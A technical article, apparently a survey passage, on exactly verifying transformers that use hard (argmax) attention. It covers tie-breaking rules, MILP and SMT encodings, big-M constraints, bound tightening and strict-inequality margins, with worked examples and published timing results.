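# Training and exactly verifying transformers with hard (argmax) attention

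## What hard attention is and what exact verification asks

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, by repeatedly moving information between positions through a step called attention. In the standard form, which practical language models use, each position takes a weighted average over all positions, with weights set by a function called softmax. In hard attention, each position instead copies from the position with the highest score. Hard attention comes from theoretical work on what transformers can compute. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that the exponentials in softmax made this analysis difficult.

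The same exponentials hinder formal verification, which tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some set, not only on test inputs. General-purpose solvers can produce such proofs for networks that consist of linear arithmetic and simple case distinctions. A transformer with hard attention is much closer to that kind of network than one with softmax.

### One attention head

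Attention happens in units called heads. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a head by its trained query, key and value matrices. When a position with vector $x$ gathers information from positions with vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the head multiplies $x$ by the query matrix to get a query $q$, and multiplies each $z_i$ by the key and value matrices to get a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The attention score $s_i$ of position $i$ is the dot product of $q$ and $k_i$, usually divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A weight function then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that add up to 1, which determine how much each value contributes to the head's output, $p_1 v_1 + \dots + p_n v_n$.

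In a standard head the weight function is softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Every weight depends on every score. For the scores (3, 7, 4, 7), the weights are about 0.009, 0.484, 0.024 and 0.484. If the values at the four positions are the numbers 10, 2, 5 and 6, the head outputs about 4.08.

Hard attention replaces softmax with argmax, which picks the largest entry. In the scores above, the second and fourth positions tie, so hard attention also needs a rule for ties. Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to a single position, even when several tie. Leftmost-hard attention picks the first of the tied positions, and rightmost-hard attention, used in *Transformers as Transducers* (2024), picks the last. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among all tied positions.

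| Weight function | Weights for scores (3, 7, 4, 7) | Output for values (10, 2, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | (0.009, 0.484, 0.024, 0.484) | 4.08 |
| Leftmost-hard | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Rightmost-hard | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 6 |
| Average-hard | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 4 |

The three hard variants agree when one score is strictly highest, but they can differ a great deal at a tie, as the last column shows. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) also allows a single winner to be drawn at random from the tied positions, but then the input no longer determines the output, which complicates proofs about the model.

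Only average-hard attention is a limit of softmax. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) defines it as the result of dividing all scores by a temperature, applying softmax, and letting the temperature go to zero. At temperature 0.5, the two losing weights in the example drop to about 0.0002 and 0.001. The tied positions keep equal weights at every temperature, so lowering the temperature cannot turn softmax into leftmost-hard attention when scores are tied.

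### The verification question

In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) state the general problem as deciding whether a network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. The property must be formally defined. Nobody can formally define which pictures show a dog, as Bollig points out, but "a small change to this picture does not change the answer" is easy to formalise.

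*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies a property of this kind for text. Each word of a sentence enters the network as a vector, and the vectors of some chosen words may each move by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The network passes if, for every allowed movement, its output for the original label stays above its output for every other label. There are infinitely many allowed inputs, so they can't all be tested one by one.

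The second example has a finite set: all strings of tokens (words or word pieces) up to a fixed length. One might ask whether any of them produces a certain output. With 50 tokens and a maximum length of 10, there are about $10^{17}$ strings, again too many to test one by one. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that ruling out an output on all such strings is co-NP-complete, even for networks with only two attention layers, one head in each and no feed-forward layers. Anyone can confirm a violating string by running the network on it, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can determine in every case whether such a string exists. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) reports that without a length limit, verification is undecidable for both softmax and average-hard transformers if their precision is finite but unbounded.

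Given enough time, an exact method either proves the property for every allowed input or returns a counterexample. Most work on transformers uses an approach that takes less computation: it computes an outer bound on what the network can output and checks whether the bound satisfies the property. If it does, the property holds. Otherwise, the check is inconclusive. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two units that use ReLU, the function that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The units compute $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the output is $a + b$, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Bounding each unit separately gives $a \le 1$ and $b \le 1$, so the bound on the output is 2 and the method raises a false alarm. The output never actually exceeds 1, because $a$ and $b$ are never both positive.

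False alarms of this sort are common in real attention networks. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, trained small attention classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.03. In their 16-patch setting, CROWN, a widely used bounding method, certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images. Replacing only its treatment of softmax with a tighter one raised the figure to 77.8% on the same networks. More than half of the images had failed because of the method rather than the model, and CROWN's output could not have shown this.

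### MILP and SMT solvers

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables may take only whole-number values. The whole-number variables carry the case distinctions. To encode $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in the toy network, add a variable $d$ that is either 0 or 1 and require

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge x, \qquad a \le d, \qquad a \le x + 1 - d.$$

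With $d = 1$ these constraints force $a = x$, and with $d = 0$ they force $a = 0$. The solver encodes $b$ the same way and maximises $a + b$. It starts with the linear relaxation, an easier problem in which the 0/1 variables may take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxation's maximum is never below the true maximum. Here it is exactly 1, so a single linear program proves the property. The bound is seldom this tight for larger networks. At $x = 0$ the relaxed constraints still permit $a = 0.5$, where the true value is 0, and such errors add up over many units. If the bound is too high, the solver branches, solving the problem once with $d = 0$ and once with $d = 1$. It continues until the bound is low enough or it finds a violation.

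An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Z3, decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. Bollig encodes ReLU here without an extra variable, as a choice between two linear cases: either $x \le 0$ and $a = 0$, or $x > 0$ and $a = x$. To verify the toy network, one combines the formulas for both units with the negation of the property, $a + b > 1.5$, and has the solver look for values that satisfy them all. The solver searches over the choices of case and uses linear programming to test each combination. One of the four combinations is impossible, since $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive, and in the other three the output is at most 1. No solution exists, so the property holds. A solution would have been a counterexample.

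For ReLU networks both routes are complete, but both can be slow in the worst case. Bollig shows that checking a network with purely linear layers against linear constraints takes only polynomial time, while finding a violating input for a ReLU network is NP-complete. The ReLU problem is harder because a network can use ReLUs to make real-valued inputs behave like bits, and so encode any logic puzzle. It can do this with the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - r) - 0.5$, which equals zero only at $r = 0$ and $r = 1$. Huang and colleagues put the practical size limit well below BERT, a language model from 2018.

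### What softmax blocks and what argmax allows

Softmax fits neither kind of solver. Multiplying out its division gives the constraint $p_i \cdot (e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}) = e^{s_i}$, which contains exponentials of unknowns and a product of unknowns. No finite list of linear cases reproduces softmax exactly. A richer logic has exponentials and products built in, but whether any algorithm can decide all of its statements is a question from Tarski that Bollig lists as open. His notes also give a proof that verifying networks with ReLU and certain smooth activation functions is equivalent to this question. One of those functions is the sigmoid, which is softmax over two scores with one set to 0.

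Argmax has no curve, only a finite set of cases determined by comparing scores. Under the leftmost rule, position 2 of four wins exactly when $s_2 > s_1$, $s_2 \ge s_3$ and $s_2 \ge s_4$, and the head then outputs $v_2$. There is one such case for each position, and the comparisons determine which applies, just as the sign of $x$ does for the two cases of ReLU. Average-hard attention needs a case for every possible set of winners, which makes fifteen for four positions, but the weights are constant within each case. If each of four positions can attend to any one of the four, a single unique-hard head has $4^4 = 256$ conceivable patterns. Argmax also makes training harder, because small changes in the scores don't change its output, so it provides no useful gradient.

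*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the difficulty of verifying a single attention head comes from the product of query and key when both vary, not from softmax. If the query is fixed and the keys vary independently in boxes or ellipsoids, the worst case of a softmax head can be computed to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. The same holds if each token comes from an explicit list of substitutes, even when the query token varies too. If a query and a key both vary in boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's result supports this. Given only an interval for each score, the exact minimum of a fixed weighted sum of $n$ softmax weights is among $n + 1$ candidates, and a sort and one sweep can find it.

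These results cover one head, or one step inside it. They do not give a MILP or SMT solver constraints that it can chain through several layers, where the inputs to one head depend on the outputs of others. The main reason to use argmax is that the attention step and the ReLU units can then be encoded in one system of constraints. Argmax removes the exponential and the division, but the query-key product remains, and it is quadratic rather than linear where both factors vary.

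*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) made a similar trade earlier, replacing softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative that can give weights of exactly zero. It encoded the network as a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints. The exact check worked on networks of about 1,600 neurons with inputs of 14 by 10 numbers, for a lane-departure warning task. Some data points took more than an hour even with the paper's heuristics, which sped up solving roughly tenfold. The paper left exact verification of softmax for future work.

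### A proof about the hard model is not a proof about the soft one

Argmax has no useful gradient, so researchers often train a network with softened choices (the soft model) and then swap in argmax to get the hard model. The soft and hard models are different functions. Softmax weights are never exactly 0 or 1, as *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) notes, except where a mask hides positions or there is only one position to attend to.

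A property can hold with hard attention and fail with softmax, as one of Bollig's exercises shows. In his example, a head's score and value at each position both equal the input number there. With hard attention, the head outputs the maximum of every sequence, and the proof takes one line. With softmax, the same matrices output about 6.89 on (3, 7, 4, 7), and they fall short of the maximum on every sequence whose entries are not all equal. Counterexamples do not automatically carry over between the two models either.

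The two models do come close when the score gap, the difference between the highest and the second-highest score, is large. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* makes softmax transformers simulate hard-attention ones by choosing a temperature that depends on the smallest gap. Ataei gives a bound for a single head: if one of $n$ positions leads all others by at least $\gamma$ on the whole input set, the softmax weights differ from the hard ones by at most

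$$\frac{2(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\gamma}}$$

in total. For four positions and a lead of 5 that is about 0.04. But over a continuous set of inputs the lead can shrink to nothing wherever one position overtakes another. Scores of 7 and 6.99 give softmax weights of 0.5025 and 0.4975, while argmax gives everything to the first. To transfer a guarantee to the soft model, one would have to prove a sufficient gap for every head over the entire input set and then carry the leftover error through all later layers. The alternative is to verify directly that the two models always give the same answer, and that puts softmax back into the solver.

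## Writing argmax attention as integer constraints

Encoding an argmax head for a MILP solver requires linear constraints and 0/1 variables that together allow exactly the outputs the head can produce. Most of this encoding already exists in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), which encodes the maximum of several numbers with one 0/1 variable per number. The same variables can select the value that an attention head copies. Nobody seems to have published solving times for this encoding on a trained argmax transformer with continuous inputs. The available measurements come from ReLU networks, binarized networks and a sparsemax transformer, so they apply to argmax attention only by analogy.

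### Selecting a position and copying its value

Take one query in one head, with attention scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Suppose each score $s_j$ stays between a lower bound $l_j$ and an upper bound $u_j$ on the whole input set. Interval arithmetic finds such bounds by carrying the smallest and largest possible value of every quantity through the network, one operation at a time. Each position gets a selection variable $z_j$, which is 1 if the head attends to position $j$ and 0 otherwise. The head attends to exactly one position:

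$$z_1 + \dots + z_n = 1.$$

The selected position must also have the highest score, so for every pair of different positions $j$ and $k$,

$$s_k - s_j \le (u_k - l_j)(1 - z_j).$$

If $z_j = 1$, the right-hand side is 0 and no other score can exceed $s_j$. If $z_j = 0$, the constraint becomes $s_k - s_j \le u_k - l_j$, which the bounds already guarantee. A linear constraint that a large constant can switch off is called a big-M constraint. The ReLU constraints $a \le d$ and $a \le x + 1 - d$ from the toy network are also big-M constraints, with a constant of 1.

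When several positions tie for the highest score, these constraints allow any of them to win, so they aren't enough to enforce a specific tie-breaking rule. The constraints are linear only if the scores are linear in the solver's variables, and the scores aren't linear when the query and key both vary.

The next step is to copy the winner's value. The head's output is $z_1 v_1 + \dots + z_n v_n$, and if the values depend on the input, each term is a product of two unknowns. Linear constraints can't reproduce a product of two real variables exactly. But $z_j$ can only be 0 or 1, so the product $z_j v_j$ has two cases and is linear in both: it equals 0 in one and $v_j$ in the other. Consider one coordinate $o$ of the output. Let $p_j$ and $q_j$ be the bounds on that coordinate of $v_j$, let $P$ be the smallest of the $p_j$, and let $Q$ be the largest of the $q_j$. With $o$ between $P$ and $Q$,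 two big-M constraints per position are enough:

$$o \le v_j + (Q - p_j)(1 - z_j), \qquad o \ge v_j - (q_j - P)(1 - z_j).$$

The constraints force $o = v_j$ for the selected position and allow anything from $P$ to $Q$ for every other position. They are exact when the selection variables $z_j$ are integers. Errors appear only in the linear relaxation, where $z_j$ can take fractional values such as 0.5.

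*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) also uses selection variables, to verify networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose neurons output one of two values. Earlier work checked a ten-label classifier by solving nine integer programs, one for each wrong label. Kim and Luedtke instead let the solver choose the wrong label with a selection variable, and turned the product of that variable and each 0/1 neuron into linear constraints. On their largest network, the typical time fell from 2,852 to 711 seconds.

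### A worked example

Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and a query compares three keys with scores

$$s_1 = x, \qquad s_2 = 0.5 - x, \qquad s_3 = -2 + 0.1x.$$

The values at the three positions are the constants 1, 3 and 10. The second key has the highest score for $x < 0.25$ and the first for $x > 0.25$, so the true output is 3 below 0.25 and 1 above it.

The scores range over $[-1, 1]$, $[-0.5, 1.5]$ and $[-2.1, -1.9]$. The third key can never be selected, because its highest possible score, −1.9, is below the second key's lowest, −0.5. We can therefore set $z_3 = 0$ and remove the key from the problem. Tjeng and colleagues use a similar test for a maximum, dropping any number whose upper bound is at or below the largest lower bound. For argmax, the upper bound must be strictly below the largest lower bound, because a key that ties for the highest score might be selected.

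Removing the key also tightens the relaxation. With the third key left in, the relaxation at $x = 0$ allows $z_3$ to reach about 0.31. Because that key's value is 10, the output can then be as high as 5.14.

Two keys remain, with $z_2 = 1 - z_1$. The values are constants, so the output is simply $z_1 + 3z_2 = 3 - 2z_1$. The comparison constraints become

$$0.5 - 2x \le 2.5(1 - z_1), \qquad 2x - 0.5 \le 1.5 z_1.$$

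At $x = 0$, the first constraint gives $z_1 \le 0.8$ and the second adds no useful bound. The relaxation therefore allows any output from 1.4 to 3, while the true output is 3.

No other encoding can raise the 1.4. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, call a formulation ideal if every corner of its relaxation has whole-number values for the 0/1 variables. The constraints above are already ideal, since the corners of their relaxation, written as $(x, z_1)$, are (−1, 0), (0.25, 0), (0.25, 1) and (1, 1). The looseness comes from the jump in argmax itself. The output is 3 at $x = -1$ and can be 1 at the tie at $x = 0.25$, and any convex region containing both points also contains the point with $x = 0$ and output 1.4.

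Now suppose the property to prove is that the output is at least 2 whenever $x \le 0.2$. Adding $x \le 0.2$ to the relaxation does not prove it, because at $x = 0.2$ the first constraint still permits $z_1 = 0.96$ and hence an output of 1.08. There are two ways to finish:

- **Branch on $z_1$.** With $z_1 = 1$, the first constraint requires $x \ge 0.25$, which contradicts $x \le 0.2$. With $z_1 = 0$, the output is 3. Both branches satisfy the property.
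- **Recompute the bounds.** For $x$ from −1 to 0.2, the first score is at most 0.2 and the second is at least 0.3. The test that removed the third key now removes the first one as well, and the output is 3 without any branching.

In the second approach, the winning position's score leads by at least 0.1 over the entire smaller domain. An argmax head therefore copies that one position and needs no 0/1 variables. For a softmax head, such a lead only limits how far the weights can be from the hard weights, as in Ataei's bound.

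### How much the bounds matter in practice

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of such bounds on a convolutional handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image when it computed the bounds over only the allowed changes to that image. When it computed them over all valid images, the average rose to 58 seconds, not counting about an hour of setup shared by all images, and the number of subproblems in the search rose from about 2 to 650. The worked example had the same problem, because the constants for $x$ up to 1 were too loose for a question about $x$ up to 0.2.

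In another test, Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate lower and upper bounds of each ReLU with a single symmetric constant, the larger of the two in absolute value. This raised the average time from 3.5 to about 4,600 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing bounds. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes this variant as fundamentally the same encoding with slightly worse bounds. A slightly oversized constant is harmless in one constraint, but each layer's bounds depend on the constraints of earlier layers, so the bounds can get looser with each layer.

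The same paper also gives evidence on elimination by comparing two networks with the same architecture but different training. In the first, the bounds left 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs undecided and ruled out an average of 6.6 digits as the answer. In the second, they left 546 ReLUs undecided and ruled out an average of 3.1 digits. Verifying the second network took 136 seconds per image, almost forty times as long as the first. Ruling out a digit at the output is the same operation as ruling out a key in an argmax head. If attention behaves similarly, the difficulty of a problem will depend mostly on how many keys the bounds fail to rule out, and much less on the initial number of keys.

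Tight bounds take time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues begin with interval arithmetic and solve a linear program only where a tighter bound could still determine which case applies. This halved their average time compared with using linear programs everywhere. A verifier for an argmax head would stop refining the upper bound on a key's score once it fell below the lower bound on another key's score.

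### Indicator constraints and SMT formulas

Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, warn that big-M constants cause numerical trouble when they are too large and make the formulation invalid when they are too small. Solvers accept a 0/1 variable that is within a small tolerance of a whole number, so with a tolerance of 0.00001 and a constant of one million, a key could count as the winner while trailing by 10. This tends to produce false counterexamples, which anyone can expose by running the network on them. A constant that is too small is more dangerous in verification because it removes real inputs from the search, so the solver may report a proof of a false property.

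Many solvers therefore accept indicator constraints, which state the condition directly:

$$z_j = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; s_k \le s_j.$$

A second set, $z_j = 1 \Rightarrow o = v_j$, copies the value. Fang and Serra recommend using indicator constraints to leave the constants to the solver. This prevents mistakes in the constants but not weak relaxations. A solver with poor bounds on the scores must either derive a poor constant or rely on branching, so computing the bounds is worthwhile with either notation.

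An SMT solver needs no constants. One can write the head as a scan from left to right that keeps the best score so far, $m_j$, and its value, $o_j$. The scan starts with $m_1 = s_1$ and $o_1 = v_1$, and each later position adds an if-then-else:

$$(m_j, o_j) = \begin{cases} (s_j, v_j) & \text{if } s_j > m_{j-1}, \\ (m_{j-1}, o_{j-1}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The head's output is $o_n$. This takes $n - 1$ tests per query and is correct even without bounds on the scores.

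An SMT solver usually has to search for longer than a MILP solver, whose relaxation can rule out many cases at once. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, presents MILP encodings as the successor to purely logical case splitting, which produces too many branches on larger networks. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, the leading SMT-based verifier at the time, at finding the smallest change that makes a digit classifier fail. The comparison does not isolate the choice of solver, because much of the speed came from bounds. An SMT encoding can also use bounds, by leaving out every key that they rule out.

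### The size of the problem

With $n$ positions, each head has $n$ queries, and each query needs $n$ selection variables. A network with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer therefore has $LHn^2$ selection variables. For two layers, four heads per layer and 16 positions, that is 2,048. Each variable appears in $n - 1 = 15$ pairwise comparisons, which makes 30,720 constraints, not counting those that copy the selected values.

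An auxiliary variable $m$ for the highest score, as in Tjeng and colleagues' encoding of a maximum, cuts this number. For each position $j$ of a query, require

$$m \ge s_j, \qquad m \le s_j + (U_j - l_j)(1 - z_j),$$

where $U_j$ is the largest upper bound among the other positions. If $z_j = 1$, then $m = s_j$, so position $j$ has the highest score. There are now two constraints per selection variable, or 4,096 in total, plus one real variable for each of the 128 queries.

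| Two layers, four heads each | 16 positions | 32 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Selection variables | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30,720 | 253,952 |
| Comparisons with a maximum variable | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Value-copying constraints (8 coordinates per value) | 32,768 | 131,072 |

Once the model includes the maximum variable, copying the values accounts for most of its size. A causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, reduces the number of selection variables from 2,048 to 1,088. Elimination by bounds further reduces the numbers in every row of the table.

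The shorter encoding, which uses a maximum variable, can have a weaker relaxation because it uses the largest upper bound among all rivals, while each pairwise constraint uses the bound of a single rival. For example, suppose three keys have scores $x$, $-x$ and 0.5, with $x$ between −1 and 1. At $x = 0.7$ the first key wins. The pairwise constraints limit the second key's weight to 0.2 in the relaxation, while the shorter encoding allows up to 0.3. One could start with the shorter encoding and add only the pairwise constraints that a relaxed solution violates.

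Argmax still needs far fewer 0/1 variables than sparsemax. *Are Transformers More Robust?* gives the nearest published exact encoding of attention, which is for sparsemax. Sparsemax requires the scores in sorted order, so the encoding uses an $n \times n$ matrix of 0/1 variables to represent the sort and $n$ more to mark which positions get positive weight. With 16 positions, that is 272 variables per query instead of the 16 that argmax needs, or 34,816 for the example network.

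The number of 0/1 variables, here 2,048, is a poor guide to whether a given problem is solvable. Tjeng and colleagues handled a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs because bounds settled most of them in advance. But *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) warns that exact big-M encodings can add thousands of 0/1 variables and sharply increase solving times for deep networks.

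### Stronger formulations, and what they guarantee for argmax

A big-M constraint uses only the range of a score and ignores which input produces it. Anderson and colleagues show how loose this can make the relaxation, using a ReLU applied to the sum of its inputs. Suppose there are ten inputs, each bounded between −1 and 1. When their values alternate between 1 and −1, the sum and the true output are both 0. The tightest convex relaxation gives exactly 0 at that point, but the big-M relaxation allows values up to 5. This error grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

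Their paper derives better constraints for the maximum of several affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) on a bounded domain with flat sides. The scores of one query have this form when they are linear in the input. But the constraints describe the value of the maximum, and attention depends on which score is largest, so only some of the paper's guarantees apply to attention.

In all of these formulations, any integer solution with $z_k = 1$ must have the $k$-th function at the maximum, so the selection variables correctly identify a maximizer.

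Sharpness, a weaker property than being ideal, does not generally carry over from max to argmax. A formulation of max is sharp if its relaxation is as tight as possible for the input and the maximum, but the relaxation may still be loose for the selection variables, which determine the copied value. For example, with scores $x$, $-x$ and 0.5 at $x = 0.7$, the sharp formulation allows a weight of 0.3 on the second key. The simple pairwise constraints allow at most 0.2, the tightest bound any convex relaxation can give at that point.

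Ideal formulations remain as tight as possible when one drops the maximum, because they describe the tightest convex region that contains every combination of input, maximum and correct selection. For two keys, Anderson and colleagues prove that their sharp formulation is also ideal. For more keys, their explicit ideal formulation gives each key $k$ its own copy of the input, which equals the input if $z_k = 1$ and zero otherwise, and confines that copy to the region where key $k$ attains the maximum. If the values are linear in the input, one can compute the head's output from the same copies, and standard results on unions of polyhedra imply that the relaxation stays as tight as possible.

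The copies are expensive. If each of 16 positions has 8 numbers, every query needs 16 copies of 128 numbers, and the 128 queries of the example network need 262,144 additional real variables. Even for ReLU networks, where each maximum has only two pieces, the ideal formulation with copies was not the fastest. Anderson and colleagues tested three approaches on small digit classifiers, with 100 verification problems per network and a limit of 30 minutes each:

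| Formulation | Typical time, standard training | Typical time, training that favours small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Ideal, with copies | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Big-M, with stronger constraints added when violated | 174 s | 9 s |

The third approach is as strong as an ideal formulation but doesn't need the copies. It uses an explicit list of constraints that makes the ReLU formulation ideal. The list is exponentially long but quick to search. For a maximum of more than two functions, the corresponding list is only guaranteed to make the formulation sharp, so the speedups in the table may not transfer to heads where many keys survive.

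One cheaper improvement does transfer. Instead of bounding two scores separately and subtracting, one can bound their difference directly. Let $D_{kj}$ be the largest value of $s_k - s_j$ on the input set, and replace the upper constraint on $m$ with

$$m \le s_j + \sum_{k \ne j} D_{kj} z_k.$$

This still uses one constraint per position, and it helps most when scores rise and fall together. Suppose $s_1 = x$ and $s_2 = x + 0.1$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. The second key always has the higher score, but the separate ranges $[-1, 1]$ and $[-0.9, 1.1]$ overlap almost completely, and the pairwise constraints allow $z_1$ to reach 0.95. The difference $s_1 - s_2$ is always −0.1, so the new constraint for the second key is $m \le s_2 - 0.1 z_1$. Since $m$ is at least $s_2$, this forces $z_1 = 0$.

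### Loose bounds in early layers

All of these guarantees apply to a single maximum. Anderson and colleagues note that combining ideal formulations of a network's parts need not give an ideal formulation of the whole network. Each layer's constants depend on bounds from the layer before, so loose bounds in one layer loosen the formulation of the next.

In the worked example, suppose a head in the next layer compares a key whose score equals the first head's output $o$ with a key whose score is always 4. If the bounds have eliminated the key with value 10, then $o$ is at most 3, so the fixed key always has the higher score and the second head needs no selection variables. If the bounds fail to eliminate the key with value 10, the upper bound on $o$ is 10, so both of the second head's keys remain and the next layer has an unnecessary choice.

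This problem is worse for argmax than for ReLU. A ReLU never widens an interval, so if its input varies by 0.01, its output varies by at most 0.01. An argmax head can turn a tiny interval into a wide one. If $x$ is within 0.001 of the crossover at 0.25, the first two scores each vary by only 0.002, yet the output ranges from 1 to 3. Shrinking the input set does not narrow that range as long as the set contains the crossover.

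Binarized networks have similar jumps, because each neuron outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. Kim and Luedtke's experiments on these networks are therefore the closest measured evidence of how weak big-M constraints become with depth. They trained nine digit classifiers with two to four hidden layers and measured the gap between the relaxation's optimum and the best solution found, as a percentage of a simple upper bound on the objective. With plain big-M constraints, the average gap ranged from 116% for the smallest network to 180% for the largest. The deeper networks were mostly wider too, so depth alone may not explain the increase. Part of the gap also arose because the big-M constants ignored the size of the allowed perturbation.

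They then tried several ways to strengthen the formulation:

| Formulation | Average gap, by network | Typical search nodes | Typical time | Solved, of 445 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain big-M | 116–180% | 9,228 | 212 s | 376 |
| With the tightest constraints for single neurons | 116–180% | 9,501 | 259 s | 370 |
| With fixed neurons | 33–109% | 78 | 41 s | 388 |
| With fixed neurons and constraints on pairs | 14–32% | 7 | 26 s | 431 |

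The tightest constraints for single neurons, taken from earlier work, did not help on these networks. Going through the network layer by layer worked much better. Kim and Luedtke checked each neuron and replaced it with a constant if no allowed perturbation could change its output. This is the counterpart in binarized networks of eliminating keys. They also looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer that could not take certain values together. A similar constraint for attention might rule out two particular queries both selecting position 3.

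These results seem to conflict with those of Anderson and colleagues, whose single-neuron constraints made verification seven times faster on one network and almost fifty times faster on another. But their networks used ReLUs, which are continuous and whose plain big-M relaxation can be tightened a lot. In the two-key example above, the plain relaxation of an argmax was already ideal and still too loose, and only branching or a smaller domain helped. Argmax attention is probably more like the binarized case, in which case tightening bounds across layers would help more than perfecting the constraints of each head.

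Bounds can be tightened across layers without solving the whole network at once. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) computes them by solving small integer programs, each covering a window of a few consecutive layers that moves through the network. The programs can run in parallel. On instances from VNN-COMP, a standard benchmark collection for neural network verification, this method gave significantly better bounds than fast propagation methods and settled some open problems. *Are Transformers More Robust?* instead tightens bounds by dividing up the input perturbations, checking the smallest first and then moving outward in rings, so that each run covers a narrower range of inputs. Both techniques would work unchanged with argmax heads whose scores are linear.

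## How ties between scores are broken and encoded

The output of an argmax head jumps at a tie. Take the two keys that survived elimination in the worked example, with scores $x$ and $0.5 - x$ and values 1 and 3. They tie at $x = 0.25$, and there the output depends entirely on the tie rule:

| Tie rule | Output for $x < 0.25$ | Output at $x = 0.25$ | Output for $x > 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 3 | 1 | 1 |
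| Rightmost | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average-hard | 3 | 2 | 1 |

ReLU also has a boundary between two cases, at an input of zero, but both cases give 0 there. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) checks parts of transformers in exact fractions, so it lets the certificate record either case when a ReLU-like unit receives exactly zero. A certificate for an attention head can't choose arbitrarily between tied positions in this way.

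On continuous inputs, ties usually occur only on a thin boundary, but they matter because solvers look for extreme points, which often lie on such boundaries. For example, a solver asked for the smallest $x$ at which the leftmost head outputs 1 returns exactly 0.25. On text, ties are common. Without position information, two copies of the same word have the same key in the first layer and tie for every query. Some networks depend on ties. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) look up the previous symbol by giving all earlier positions the same score and breaking the tie with the rightmost rule. With the leftmost rule, the same head would read the first symbol of the string, so the tie rule can change what a network computes.

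### Strict and non-strict comparisons

Under the leftmost rule, position $j$ wins exactly when

$$s_j > s_k \ \text{ for all } k < j, \qquad s_j \ge s_k \ \text{ for all } k > j.$$

Under the leftmost rule, the selected position's score must be strictly greater than every earlier score, because an earlier position with an equal score would have won the tie. Later scores may be equal to it, because a later position would have lost the tie. The rightmost rule swaps these two conditions. Bollig also applies the leftmost rule to a classifier's label, choosing the lowest-numbered class among those with the highest output, so ties must be handled in the network's final decision as well as in its attention heads.

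One exception arises when a mask lets each position attend only to earlier positions. The first position then has nothing to attend to, and Yang and colleagues set its attention output to zero. If an encoding still required one winner for that query, it would have no solution on any input, and the solver would report every property as proved.

MILP solvers accept only non-strict inequalities. A strict inequality excludes its boundary, so a largest or smallest value may not exist. For example, key 2 wins for every $x$ below 0.25, but there is no largest such $x$. There are two workarounds, which err in opposite directions.

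### Requiring a margin

One can replace $s_j > s_k$ with $s_j \ge s_k + \varepsilon$ for a small positive constant $\varepsilon$. In the example, key 1 is still selected when $x \ge 0.25$, but key 2 is now selected only when $x \le 0.25 - \varepsilon/2$. An input between the thresholds has no feasible selection, so the encoding excludes it.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and the property is that the output is at most 2 for every $x$ from 0.2496 to 1. The property is false because the head outputs 3 from 0.2496 up to 0.25. In the model, however, key 2 can win only up to 0.2495, so the solver finds no output other than 1 and reports a proof.

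In a larger network, such as the example with 16 positions and 128 selections per input, a near-tie in any one selection excludes the whole input. A near-tie occurs when an earlier key scores less than $\varepsilon$ below the winner.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ shrinks this gap but does not eliminate it, and the solver's tolerance limits how small $\varepsilon$ can usefully be. Gurobi, a widely used MILP solver, accepts constraint violations of up to $10^{-6}$ by default, so with a smaller margin it can accept a tie as a strict win.

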